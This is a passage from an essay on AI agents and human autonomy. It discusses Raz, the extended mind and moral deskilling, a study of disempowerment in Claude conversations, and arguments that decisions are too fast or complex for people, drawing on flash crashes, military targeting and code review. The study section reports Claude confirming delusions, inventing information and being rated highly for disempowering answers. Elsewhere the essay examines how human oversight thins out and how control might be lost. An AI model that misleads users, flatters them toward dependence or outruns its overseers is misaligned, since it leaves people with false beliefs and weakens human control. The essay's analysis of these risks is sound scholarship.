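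The altered agent might happen to pick the same charities for another year. Her money would still go where she wanted, but only because the company's interests coincided with hers, so she would already have lost some control over it. Frankfurt similarly thought that people lack free will if their will matches their higher desires only by luck.

A loyal agent that misreads a charity's accounts may also send the money to the wrong place, but it is still acting on her aims rather than someone else's. Greater accuracy would solve that problem but not the problem with the altered agent, which might be extremely accurate at finding charities that pay.

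Finally, suppose the company shuts the service down. If the teacher knows what she cares about and only needs three weeks to research charities, she depended on the agent for labour. That dependence could be inconvenient, but it need not make her earlier choices any less her own. If she cannot say what she wants the money to achieve, she lacks something autonomy requires, and she may have lacked it for years while the agent worked.

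Even then, the agent may not be the cause. Many people who choose their own charities give to whoever knocks on the door and would struggle to explain their priorities. The right comparison is with how well she could have answered before she started using the agent.

### Following an authority for one's own reasons

The philosopher Robert Wolff argued that obeying any authority is incompatible with moral autonomy. *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism* (Gur, 2024) compares this claim with the best-known reply, by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Raz argued that an authority's job is to serve the people who follow it by helping them do what they already have reason to do.

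Raz (2006), in *The Problem of Authority*, defended two conditions for this kind of authority. The first, the normal justification thesis, is that a person would act more in line with the reasons that apply to her by trying to follow the authority than by trying to follow those reasons directly. The second, the independence condition, is that acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself on the matter in question.

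Raz accepted that following an authority means setting aside some of one's own reasoning. In his earlier work he used the example of two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator. The arbitrator should decide on the reasons that already apply to them, but they gain nothing from her ruling if each obeys it only after reconsidering the whole case and agreeing. Similarly, the customer who cannot tell when an agent's choice of phone contract is wrong gains nothing by asking it if she follows only the recommendations she would have reached alone.

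This directly answers the argument from replaced reasoning. People who follow a good authority do replace some of their reasoning, but they may act more faithfully on their own reasons as a result. The condition also requires more than accuracy. If the teacher has spent her life opposing smoking, an agent that earns her an extra 2% on her savings by buying tobacco shares does not help her act on her reasons.

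Raz's theory fits software agents imperfectly. *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority* (Cyr, 2019) applies it to governments' use of AI and distinguishes theoretical authorities, which give people reasons to believe something, from practical authorities, which give them reasons to act. A weather forecaster is a theoretical authority and a judge is a practical one. An agent that books a flight gives its user neither kind of reason, since it acts without telling the user to do anything. Raz's conditions can still help someone decide whether to delegate a task, but they don't apply to each action the agent then takes.

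A person who usually meets Raz's conditions may still want to stop the agent when it chooses badly. *Against Deference to Authority*, which concerns obedience to the state, argues that a habit of obeying that people can break when necessary is likely to produce better results than excluding their own reasons altogether. The same is probably true of agents. The teacher could follow her agent's choices by default and intervene if it sent the whole £5,000 to a charity she had never heard of. She would lose little of the benefit if she intervened only when something was plainly wrong.

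Much of the disagreement concerns the independence condition. Most people would say that a person should choose their own husband or wife, even if an agent were better at predicting happy marriages, but few would say the same about choosing a boiler. Raz's conditions do not specify every decision that people should make for themselves, and people will reasonably disagree about a child's school, a vote or the wording of a eulogy. A person who thinks there are very few such decisions can delegate almost everything without violating the condition as she understands it, so a critic would have to persuade her that she is wrong about which decisions are worth making herself.

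### Whether an agent can be part of the mind

Another reply to the argument denies that the agent's reasoning is foreign to the person. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address there. Inga, who has an ordinary memory, recalls the address when she wants to go. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook plays the same role for Otto that memory plays for Inga, so it should count as part of his mind. If an agent could play such a role, someone who used it would be reasoning with a larger mind, not replacing her own reasoning.

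Clark returned to the subject in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), arguing that people have always thought with tools and that combining brains with outside resources is part of human nature. He also argues that people need to become better at judging what to rely on and when, and that education should teach this skill.

Clark and Chalmers set conditions for counting something a person consults as part of that person's mind. Otto always has his notebook with him, can use it easily and trusts it automatically. He also accepted the information in it when he wrote it down, though they were less sure that this last condition was necessary. A personal agent can be always available and easy to use, but it does not meet the last condition, because it produces judgements that its user has never considered.

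Clark and Chalmers's condition of automatic trust causes more trouble when applied to agents. The more readily a person accepts whatever an agent proposes, the better the agent fits their description of an external aid that is part of her mind, and the more likely she is to miss its mistakes. Otto can safely trust his notebook because nobody else writes in it, whereas a company can change an agent overnight.

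Even if an agent were part of its user's mind, the user might not be autonomous. The unwilling smoker's craving is part of his mind, and it is the standard example of something that undermines self-government. The thought experiments also become more alarming if the agent is part of the teacher's mind. A company that secretly altered it would be interfering with her mind, and withdrawing it would be more like injuring her than cancelling a subscription. The extended mind is therefore a better argument for giving people rights over their agents than for relying on agents without concern.

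A more modest claim is that software agents can support autonomy even if they are not part of the user's mind. Christman (2025), in *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, describes Joel Anderson's idea that people need "scaffolding" to live autonomously, including technology and the built environment as well as other people. A ramp does not have to be part of a wheelchair user's body to let him go where he chooses. Likewise, an agent that explains official letters can help a newcomer run her own life.

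### Moral skill and the decisions worth keeping

In *Toward an Ethics of AI Assistants* (2018), John Danaher examined several of these objections: that assistants weaken people's thinking, reduce their autonomy and damage their relationships. He thought none of them ruled out using assistants in general, but some were legitimate in particular cases.

As part of his framework, Danaher asks whether an activity matters for its result or for its own sake. Someone who hands over the scheduling of dentist appointments loses nothing she valued. Someone who has an assistant write affectionate messages to her partner may lose the point of sending them, even if the assistant writes better messages than she does, because the partner values her attention as well as the words. Danaher also borrows a distinction from the scientist David Krakauer between tools that leave people more capable after they stop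 using them and tools that leave them less capable. An abacus can train its user to calculate mentally, while a calculator usually does not.

In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), Shannon Vallor argued that people develop practical wisdom by repeatedly dealing with moral situations. They learn to notice that a colleague is upset, to tell when a rule is unfair in the case at hand, and to judge how much honesty a friend can bear. The experiments on pilots, doctors and pupils did not measure these skills. People may lose them, or never acquire them, if machines take over the situations in which they practise. Technology could also, in principle, help people practise more, which is the "upskilling" in her title.

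A manager might let an agent decide requests for compassionate leave. The agent may apply the policy more consistently than she did, and her staff may prefer it. But she would no longer hear why people need the time, and after five years she may be worse at recognising a case the policy fails to cover. Losing this ability would affect her autonomy more than forgetting how to format a report, because she uses that ability to work out what she thinks is right.

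Vallor's argument is a plausible prediction, but none of the evidence on colonoscopy or fractions tests it. Moral skills may last better than navigation skills because people use them constantly with family, friends and strangers. An agent that handles leave requests removes only one of many sources of practice. A person who also asked an agent how to answer her sister and whether to forgive a neighbour would be more at risk of losing these skills.

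Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that good character and practical judgement allow people to use systems they do not understand. In one example, software wrongly flags a person as a threat, and a guard who looks at the video sees that the person is unarmed. They contend that such judgement cannot be written down as rules, because otherwise engineers could put it into the software. This does not follow for systems that learn from examples, which can pick up patterns that no engineer has put into words. Their argument is stronger on responsibility, because only a person can answer for a decision to use force.

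They also describe judgement as a finite resource, which seems to conflict with Vallor's view that it needs exercise. Both views could be right over different periods. A manager who has settled 30 small disputes by four o'clock may judge the next one badly, so an agent that handles the small ones could help her that afternoon. If it handled all of them for ten years, her judgement might weaken from lack of practice.

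### Signs of lost autonomy in conversations with Claude

Only observation can show how often people rely on software agents in ways that philosophers would call harmful. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such reliance in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers, Sharma and McCain, work at Anthropic.

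Under one definition, people are "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not true to their own values, or their actions are out of line with those values. This does not depend on how much wealth or freedom a person has. A millionaire can be more disempowered in this sense than a prisoner who understands his circumstances and acts on his values within them. Situational disempowerment is also distinct from the gradual disempowerment of whole societies, which concerns people's influence over institutions.

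Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might mislead her into thinking the forest is scrubland. It might press her into putting economic needs above the environment when that does not reflect what she really values. Or she might see the facts clearly and hold to her values, but the public comment she asks it to draft might not express her position.

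A transcript rarely shows a person's values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this to visiting a doctor, who controls the prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about her illness. The doctor could harm the patient, but doesn't if he acts as she would want. To find cases where disempowerment had occurred, the researchers looked for signs such as a user regretting a message or acting on a false belief. The table combines their figures with those in an Anthropic summary.

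| Kind of distortion | What counts as severe potential | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | The user leaves many decisions and actions to Claude | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

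Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Milder cases were much more common, occurring in between one in 70 and one in 50. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those about software development. This fits the idea that reliance threatens autonomy most when a decision depends on the person's values.

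Some users asked Claude to write every word of their romantic messages and tell them how many hours to wait before sending them. Others sent relatives or former partners messages that Claude had drafted, then wrote things like "it wasn't me". They had effectively discovered that they did not endorse what they had done. Users who came to believe in conspiracies against them mostly expressed no regret.

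The rates are less certain than they look. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the conversations. In a test, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but this counts a conversation as a match even if the model rated it severe and the human rated it moderate. Because severe cases are so rare, a small error rate could greatly change the results. If the model wrongly gave the severe rating for beliefs to one in every 2,000 harmless conversations, about 750 of the roughly 1,150 severe cases would be mistakes. The model probably missed some cases too, since people who regret taking advice may never return to tell the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

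The figures also count conversations, not people. Someone who has five conversations a day has about 1,800 a year, and would experience severe distortion of beliefs once or twice a year on average if it occurred at random. It almost certainly doesn't, because vulnerable users and personal topics account for a disproportionate share of cases. To find out how many people are affected, researchers would need to follow the same users across many conversations.

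### Why it rose, and why people liked it

Sharma and colleagues looked for trends in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Moderate or severe potential became more common in these conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics cannot explain the whole increase.

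The researchers do not attribute the rise to any cause. It began around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued gradually over several months. A change of model alone would probably have produced a sudden jump. People may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude. Or, as the models made fewer basic mistakes, fewer people may have sent ratings to complain about them, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the total.

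Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. These ratings record approval in the moment, so they don't establish that users would endorse heavy reliance after reflection. The difference between the two is visible in the ratings, which fell below average where there were signs that users had acted against their values or made judgements that weren't truly theirs. This is partly built into the method, since one of the signs was regret. Ratings stayed above average where users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because those users still thought the beliefs were true.

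A model trained to earn high ratings could learn to encourage the same behaviour. Sharma and colleagues tested this with one of the models that Anthropic uses to score answers during training. On 360 artificial prompts, picking the answers it scored highest did not much raise the share of disempowering answers, which users appeared to prefer, but it did not reduce that share either.

Anthropic stresses that most of the users asked what to do, accepted the answer and came back for more, rather than being passively manipulated. Their cases are closer to the retired teacher with her loyal adviser than to the one whose agent a company has secretly altered. Their willingness counts in favour of their autonomy, but not decisively, because a person in acute distress who writes that she cannot think for herself may not be able to authorise much.

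### Deference and lost skill without disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues hold that deferring to someone is not in itself disempowering. Children defer to their parents, and some adults choose relationships in which another person has authority over them. The researchers count deference as disempowering only if it leads to false beliefs, value judgements that are not the person's own, or actions against the person's values. Their position is close to Raz's but has no equivalent of his independence condition. A man who let an agent choose his wife would not count as disempowered if the choice suited his values perfectly.

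They treat deskilling in the same way. Someone who uses GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars has lost a skill but can still see the world accurately and act on her values. Losing a skill is disempowering only if the person needs it to perceive reality, to sense what matters to her or to act accordingly. Vallor's moral skills are plainly needed for this. So is the ability to tell whether a budget is sound, for a manager whose ability to act on her values depends on how the money is spent.

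The definition reflects a choice to measure what happens to people rather than what they are capable of. This avoids condemning people for relying on others, which everyone does, and gives researchers something to look for in a transcript. But autonomy is a capacity, and it can shrink for years before anything goes wrong. The teacher with the loyal adviser would show no sign of disempowerment in any of her conversations, even if she had long ago lost the ability to say what she cared about.

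Disempowerment, as defined here, is also broader than loss of autonomy. A person who believes something false because of an honest error in a newspaper counts as somewhat disempowered, although on many accounts she still governs herself. Most of the severe cases in the study concerned distorted beliefs and value judgements. Severe cases were rarest in the category of actions, which is the most relevant to whether people hand over their choices.

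That category may be the one that changes most as people move from chatbots to agents. People who sent a message Claude had drafted had to copy it and press "send" themselves, which gave them a chance to notice that it did not sound like them. An agent with access to their email can send the message without giving them that chance. Sharma and colleagues' definition already covers actions taken on a person's behalf, but their data came from a chatbot, so their figures do not measure how often agents act against their users' values.

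## The claim that decisions have become too fast and complex for people

Most people who leave a decision to a chatbot could have made it themselves. But since the early decades of computing, writers have made versions of the argument that people will have to leave decisions to machines because events are becoming too fast and too complex for them.

### Wiener's warning about speed

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener accepted that people might eventually be able to understand anything their machines did, but he worried that they would understand it too late. A driver who sees a wall and brakes may still hit it because people take time to react. Similarly, people may be able to switch a machine off but not find out in time that they should.

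People can be too slow to intervene even when they have months to do so. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Its owner goes bankrupt because he learns that he has made far too many bottles six months after he should have stopped production. People can prevent harm only if they can notice a problem, understand it and act before the damage becomes irreversible. Wiener concluded that anyone who starts a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want.

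Arthur Samuel of IBM had written the kind of program Wiener had in mind, one that learned to play checkers well enough to beat Samuel himself. In a reply in *Science* the same year (reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*), he wrote that "a machine is not a genie", that it has no will of its own, and that any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's. Two decades later, Samuel (1981) still thought that Wiener's fears had been "largely unjustified" and that people who shared them were blaming the computer for human failings.

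Samuel's reply counters the idea that machines will rebel, but Wiener's argument does not depend on rebellion. Wiener retold the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom almost drowns him only by following his instructions to fetch water. He also agreed that human failings were part of the problem. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, he called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness".

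### Weizenbaum's reply

By the 1970s some people were defending computers by arguing that they had arrived just in time to save large institutions from work they could no longer manage. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, attacked this idea in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). *Computer power conserves power* (2021), an essay on the book, describes one of his examples, a memorandum to the US Navy by the computer pioneer J. W. Forrester. Forrester wrote that people in a military organisation could not pass on information fast enough for modern air warfare, however good their judgement was.

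Weizenbaum agreed that the computer had come just in time, but asked "in time for what?" He thought it had preserved centralised institutions that would otherwise have had to change. An organisation whose headquarters could not cope with all its information could have let smaller units decide more for themselves, or stopped making some kinds of decision, but a computer let it avoid both changes. Weizenbaum also noted that when businesses studied their operations before buying a computer, they often found ways to improve without one, but bought one anyway because computers were fashionable or prestigious.

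Weizenbaum's argument is more persuasive about offices than about air defence, since a country can reorganise its command but cannot slow down the enemy's bombers. It is also impossible to observe what institutions would have done without computers. But when someone claims that a decision has become too fast or complex for people, it is still worth asking, as he did, what made it so and whether that could be changed instead of handing the decision to a computer.

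### The passage that Joy reprinted

The best-known statement of the argument from complexity comes from Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematician whose bombs killed three people and wounded many others. Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and reprinted it in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but saw some merit in the reasoning.

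The passage assumes that machines will eventually do everything better than people. It predicts that as society becomes more complex, people will leave more decisions to machines because the results are better, not that people will knowingly surrender power or that machines will seize it. In this account, the decisions that keep society running will eventually be too complex for people to make intelligently. People will then be unable to turn the machines off, because they will depend on them so heavily that doing so "would amount to suicide".

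Joy discussed these ideas with the computer designer Danny Hillis. Kurzweil had predicted that people would merge with robots, and Hillis said the change would come gradually and people would get used to it. This would not be a reassuring reply to Kaczynski's passage, which describes people losing control by gradually getting used to depending on machines.

### The argument in premises

The modern argument combines these concerns:

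1. People cannot respond quickly enough to make some decisions in time.
2. Some decisions are too complex for people to understand.
3. Whoever keeps a person in each decision will lose to rivals who do not.
4. People cannot take back control once they have handed it over.

The argument's conclusion is that people will permanently lose control of many important decisions. Wiener argued for the premise about speed, and Kaczynski's passage relies on the premises about complexity and irreversibility. Competition is implicit in Forrester's memorandum, since a navy that decides too slowly may lose a battle.

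The premises about speed and complexity concern what people can do, while those about competition and irreversibility depend on how organisations and societies behave. Markets, war and software provide evidence on both speed and complexity.

### Price swings that nobody could stop

In many activities, people need about a second to notice something and react. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) note that even a chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate. They also mention a computer chip that could prepare a trade in 740 nanoseconds. In the time the grandmaster needs, the chip could prepare nearly 900,000 trades, one after another.

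*Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013) is well-known evidence for the claim that decisions have become too fast for people. Johnson and colleagues searched stock prices from 2006 to 2011 for swings of more than 0.8% that took less than 1.5 seconds and included at least ten consecutive price changes in the same direction. They found 18,520, or more than ten for each trading day. The distribution of swing sizes also changed when they included swings shorter than a second. They interpreted this change as a transition from a market of people and machines to one in which only machines affect prices.

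No trader could have stopped one of these swings once it began, but this does not show that interactions between machines caused them. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018) found in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* that in at least 60% of such swings, the largest part of the price change came from a single market order, an instruction to buy or sell immediately at the best available price.

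Machines have taken over more of the trading since then, and the swings continue. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, counted 526 swings in 100 heavily traded US stocks in 2014 and 1,461 in a largely similar group in 2021. However, 492 of the 2021 swings happened on one day in January, when many investors who had bet on prices falling were forced to buy. Most swings came soon after the main trading session opened or after it closed. Henrichs and colleagues suggest that the swings happen when few orders are waiting, so that one large order from either a person or a program can move the price sharply.

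A 1% swing in one company's shares is bad luck for anyone who sells at the wrong moment, but it is not a disaster. The claim that decisions have become too fast for people would matter more if fast trading could cause much larger losses before anyone could intervene.

### The flash crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell and recovered within minutes in what became known as the flash crash. A fund had started selling 75,000 futures contracts linked to the S&P 500 share index, using a program that sold in proportion to recent trading volume, whatever the price. Between 2:32 and 2:45 pm it sold about 35,000 of them, worth roughly $1.9 billion, according to official findings quoted in the journal article *The Flash Crash*. High-speed traders bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them to each other. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*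 reports that about 27,000 changed hands this way in some 15 seconds. This increased the trading volume, which made the program sell more.

By 2:45:28, outstanding buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. The exchange's software then automatically paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Prices stabilised and began to rise, while the fund's program kept selling until 2:51.

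People could not have followed the last seconds of the fall, and it took software to pause trading in time. But the fund's program had been selling for 13 minutes by then, which was long enough for someone to stop it. They might not have realised that they should, since the market was already doing badly that day. The fund could also have given the program a minimum price before starting it.

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said the pause led to the recovery by giving traders time to place new orders. A committee advising the regulators agreed that the pause had worked well but thought five seconds might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. The timing supports this view, although prices might have recovered anyway. The pause did not prevent a second shortage of buyers, which began at about the same time in the shares of individual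 companies.

### Missiles, bombing targets and computer worms

The claim about speed is stronger in war, because an enemy has no reason to slow down. On 23 March 2003 a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members, after its software classified the plane as an incoming missile. A British inquiry found that the operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They could have refused in that time, but they couldn't have discovered that the software was wrong, which is the problem Wiener described. The inquiry also criticised the criteria for identifying missiles and the operators' training, both of which people had settled long before.

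People choosing targets to bomb usually have more time. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported, citing six intelligence officers, that an AI system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. It also reported that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts examined targets independently.

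If the magazine's account is right, much of the haste came from commanders who wanted more targets. Spending an hour on each name would have taken 180 times as long, but 100 officers could have examined all 37,000 names in a little over nine 40-hour weeks. This would not have made the decisions right, but people could have given them far more thought.

Cyber defence combines very fast events with slow preparation. In January 2003 Slammer, a program that copied itself across the internet, initially doubled the number of computers it had infected every 8.5 seconds and reached about 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Only automatic defences could have responded in time. Yet Microsoft had published a fix six months earlier, and organisations that had installed it were safe. Attackers who use AI to find and exploit flaws can shorten the time defenders have to prepare, so defenders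 will probably have to automate more of their response.

### Setting limits in advance

People can control a process without making each decision in it. Someone who sets a thermostat controls the temperature of a room, even though the thermostat decides when to turn the heating on. In each of the fast cases above, there was something that people could have decided beforehand:

| Case | Time to respond | Possible earlier decision |
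|---|---|---|
| Swing in a share price | Less than 1.5 seconds | When to cancel trades made at mistaken prices |
| Patriot battery | About a minute | Which objects the software should classify as missiles |
| Slammer worm | Ten minutes | Whether to install the fix |
| Fund's selling program | 13 minutes | The lowest price it could accept |

This is a strong reply to the speed premise. On this view, people are too slow to make some decisions, but they need not lose control of what happens as a result.

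Its main weakness is that people have to foresee what might go wrong. On 24 August 2015, automatic halts designed to calm trading in individual shares and funds went off nearly 1,300 times, and traders struggled to value funds that held shares whose trading had stopped. Setting limits also becomes harder as agents take on more varied work. It is easy to cap the price an agent pays for a television, but much harder to write a rule that stops it from sending a tactless email.

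### Who sets the pace

Trading halts also show that the pace of decisions is often a choice. A month after the flash crash, US regulators approved a rule that stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported. Separate rules halt the whole market, usually for 15 minutes, when the S&P 500 falls by 7%, 13% or 20%. This gives people time to read the news and reconsider their plans.

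Falling prices triggered several of these halts in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The MWCB Working Group, which reviewed them, concluded that they had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. Nobody can know how prices would have moved without the halts, but the markets did not need to operate at machine speed throughout the crisis.

Trading halts work because an exchange or regulator can impose them on every trader at once. Nobody can order a 15-minute halt during a missile attack, and rivals with no common authority may each be afraid to slow down alone. The claim that the pace is a choice is therefore strongest within a single organisation or under shared rules.

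Some increases in speed do not benefit the people who pay for them. Johnson and colleagues describe a new transatlantic cable built to cut communication times between British and American traders by five milliseconds. The first trader to use it gains an advantage, but once every rival uses it too, they have all spent money and none is ahead. Fast trading may have made shares cheaper for ordinary investors to buy and sell, but someone saving for retirement is unlikely to notice another five milliseconds.

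Economists have proposed collecting traders' orders and processing them together, perhaps ten times a second, so that traders would gain little by being slightly faster. This would remove some wasteful haste, but it would not return the decisions to people, who would still be too slow to take part in every round.

### The arithmetic of review

Agents can outpace people even when none of their actions is urgent. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions an hour and a person needs two minutes to check each one. The person can check 30 actions an hour, or 15% of them:

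share checked = 60 / (minutes per check × actions per hour) = 60 / (2 × 200) = 0.15

Checking every action would take nearly seven people, or one person spending only 18 seconds on each. If the agent worked twice as fast, one person making full checks could cover only 7.5% of its actions.

But the person can choose which 30 actions to check. Suppose ten of the 200 are hard to undo, such as payments, and the software holds these until someone approves them. Checking them takes 20 minutes, which leaves time to check a random 20 of the other 190. If the agent makes the same mistake in ten of those 190 actions, the sample has about a 68% chance of including at least one of them. If the mistake continues at that rate for three hours, the chance rises to about 97%. A mistake that occurs only once has about an 11% chance of being in the sample.

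One person can therefore supervise a fast agent fairly well if its worst mistakes are easy to identify in advance and most of its other mistakes recur. The person must also keep paying attention, and people who approve many requests often stop doing so. They would probably miss a rare mistake in an action that looked harmless.

### A company that doubled its output

A software company encountered this problem on a large scale when its chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It measures output by the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code.

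Output per developer reached 2.09 times its earlier level in April 2026. By comparing each developer's output before and after they started using AI, He and colleagues estimated that AI tools raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at the same time, so the researchers could not tell how much of it was due to AI.

The total number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to deal with, and the company left much of the work to AI reviewers:

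| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed more pull requests at the end than at the start, even though the percentage they reviewed fell. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. People reviewed 89 of the 100 and about 211 of the 310, so the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

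The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise and may have fallen slightly. This is good evidence against a sudden fall in quality, and it suggests that a company can safely leave many changes without human review. However, developers usually reverse a change because someone has noticed a problem, and He and colleagues point out that their measures miss other defects and changes that make the code harder to maintain. AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to approval, so people were still holding up the work.

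The case supports the claim that people cannot keep up with agents, but the company itself chose the pace. It could have set a target for human review as well as for output, which He and colleagues recommend. They also suggest deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without a person.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed about 80% of changes to open-source AI projects when there was no sign that AI had written them. Among developers who ran fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%. But these developers' rate was already below average in early 2024, at about 50%, before such agents were in use, so the agents probably explain only part of the difference.

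Reviewers also use AI to keep up. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers said they used it to understand changes or guide their review, and 25% said they used it to decide which changes deserved their attention. This can help them use limited time well, but they may never look at the changes that the AI ranked as unimportant.

### Decisions that are hard to make but easy to check

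Making a decision and checking it can differ greatly in difficulty, though the complexity premise assumes they are equally hard. Mathematical proofs are a clear example. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. The proof relied on long computer calculations, and after several years a panel of 12 referees could say only that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales and his colleagues then rewrote it in a formal language so that a computer program could check every step, and finished in 2014.

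A proof checker of this kind can be a fairly small program, and it works the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, which can take skill but is much easier than following the whole proof. Wiener's advice about machines that people can't interrupt applies here too, because people most need to get the purpose right. They can safely use a result whose proof has been checked, even if they don't understand why it is true.

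Many practical problems are, at least in part, easier to check than to solve. A timetable for a thousand school lessons is hard to produce, but anyone can check whether it puts a teacher in two rooms at once. Software is harder to check, because tests cover only the cases that someone thought of.

The difference matters more as agents take on longer tasks. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, defined a model's time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes in March 2025, after it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, nearly six times as long.

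METR explains that the figure of nearly five hours refers to the human labour a model can replace, not to how long the model worked alone, and that models usually finish much faster than people. The figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than 20. For an updated set of tasks later that month, METR (2026) had timed people on only five of the 31 longest and estimated the times for the rest.

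Long time horizons are weak evidence that work has become too complex for people, because METR defines them by how long people need for the same tasks. But as horizons lengthen, checking a model's work by repeating it becomes less practical. A model fails half the time on tasks at its time horizon, so somebody has to check its work, and redoing a five-hour task would take a person more than half a working day. The length of the task hardly matters for checking if a ten-minute test can reveal whether the answer is right.

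### Decisions that are hard to make and hard to check

Some events remain hard to explain even when experts have plenty of time. On 15 October 2014 the prices of US government bonds swung sharply. Investigators later examined data on individual participants' trades but found no clear single cause, according to *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance*. The paper adds that interactions between trading algorithms, which people use to cope with complexity, had made the markets more complex and opaque.

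But people made important decisions they did not fully understand long before AI. Joy's own examples of unintended consequences were the overuse of antibiotics, which produced resistant bacteria, and the use of DDT, which produced resistant mosquitoes. If complexity alone took away people's control, they would have lost much of it already. Societies have managed by dividing the work among specialists and correcting some of their mistakes later.

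Long-range policy is especially hard to check. Suppose a coastal city asks an agent how high to build a sea wall that should last 80 years. The answer depends on the climate, the cost of building and how many people will live there. It also depends on how much today's residents should pay to protect people not yet born, which no calculation can settle. Officials can check the agent's arithmetic and see whether different assumptions change its answer, but they cannot test the decision as a whole, because they cannot see how the same 80 years would have gone with a different wall.

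This weakens Kaczynski's assumption that people will hand over decisions because machines get better results. Unlike forecasters waiting for a hurricane, the city could not compare the results of different sea walls for decades, if ever, so it would have little evidence that the agent decided better than its engineers and elected council. It might still defer to the agent because it had done well on other tasks or explained itself fluently, but those are much weaker reasons. Accurate predictions of the sea level over the next five years would be better evidence, but only for part of the decision.

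Decisions like this are also rarely urgent. Wiener observed that politics and science move so much more slowly than the people taking part that each person sees only a little of the process. The city could spend a year comparing proposals from its engineers and several agents, and ask residents how much risk they would accept. It could then build a lower wall on foundations strong enough for a higher one, and wait 20 years to decide whether to raise it. By then it would know more about the sea and how well each adviser had predicted it.

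## When organisations and societies cannot do without agents

A city can take its time deciding on a sea wall only if it still employs people who can judge the proposals. An organisation can lose such people even if none of its members becomes less skilled.

Suppose 100 people at an accounting firm can prepare a difficult tax report by hand, and the firm buys software that does it for them. Each year 10% of the remaining original staff leave, and their replacements only ever use the software. Even if nobody forgets anything, 59 of the original group remain after five years and 35 after ten. If the firm needs 40 of them to get through a failure of the software, it can no longer do so by the end of the ninth year.

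Meanwhile, going back to the manual method gets more expensive. The firm stops running courses on it and sets deadlines by the software's speed. If the firm also takes on twice as many clients, it needs 80 people instead of 40 to cope with a software failure.

### The accounting firm that removed its software

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, traced this kind of dependence at a firm in northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. The firm's accountants are apparently the ones whose forgotten routines Scientific American described, though they had used their system for seven years, not for over a decade as the magazine reported.

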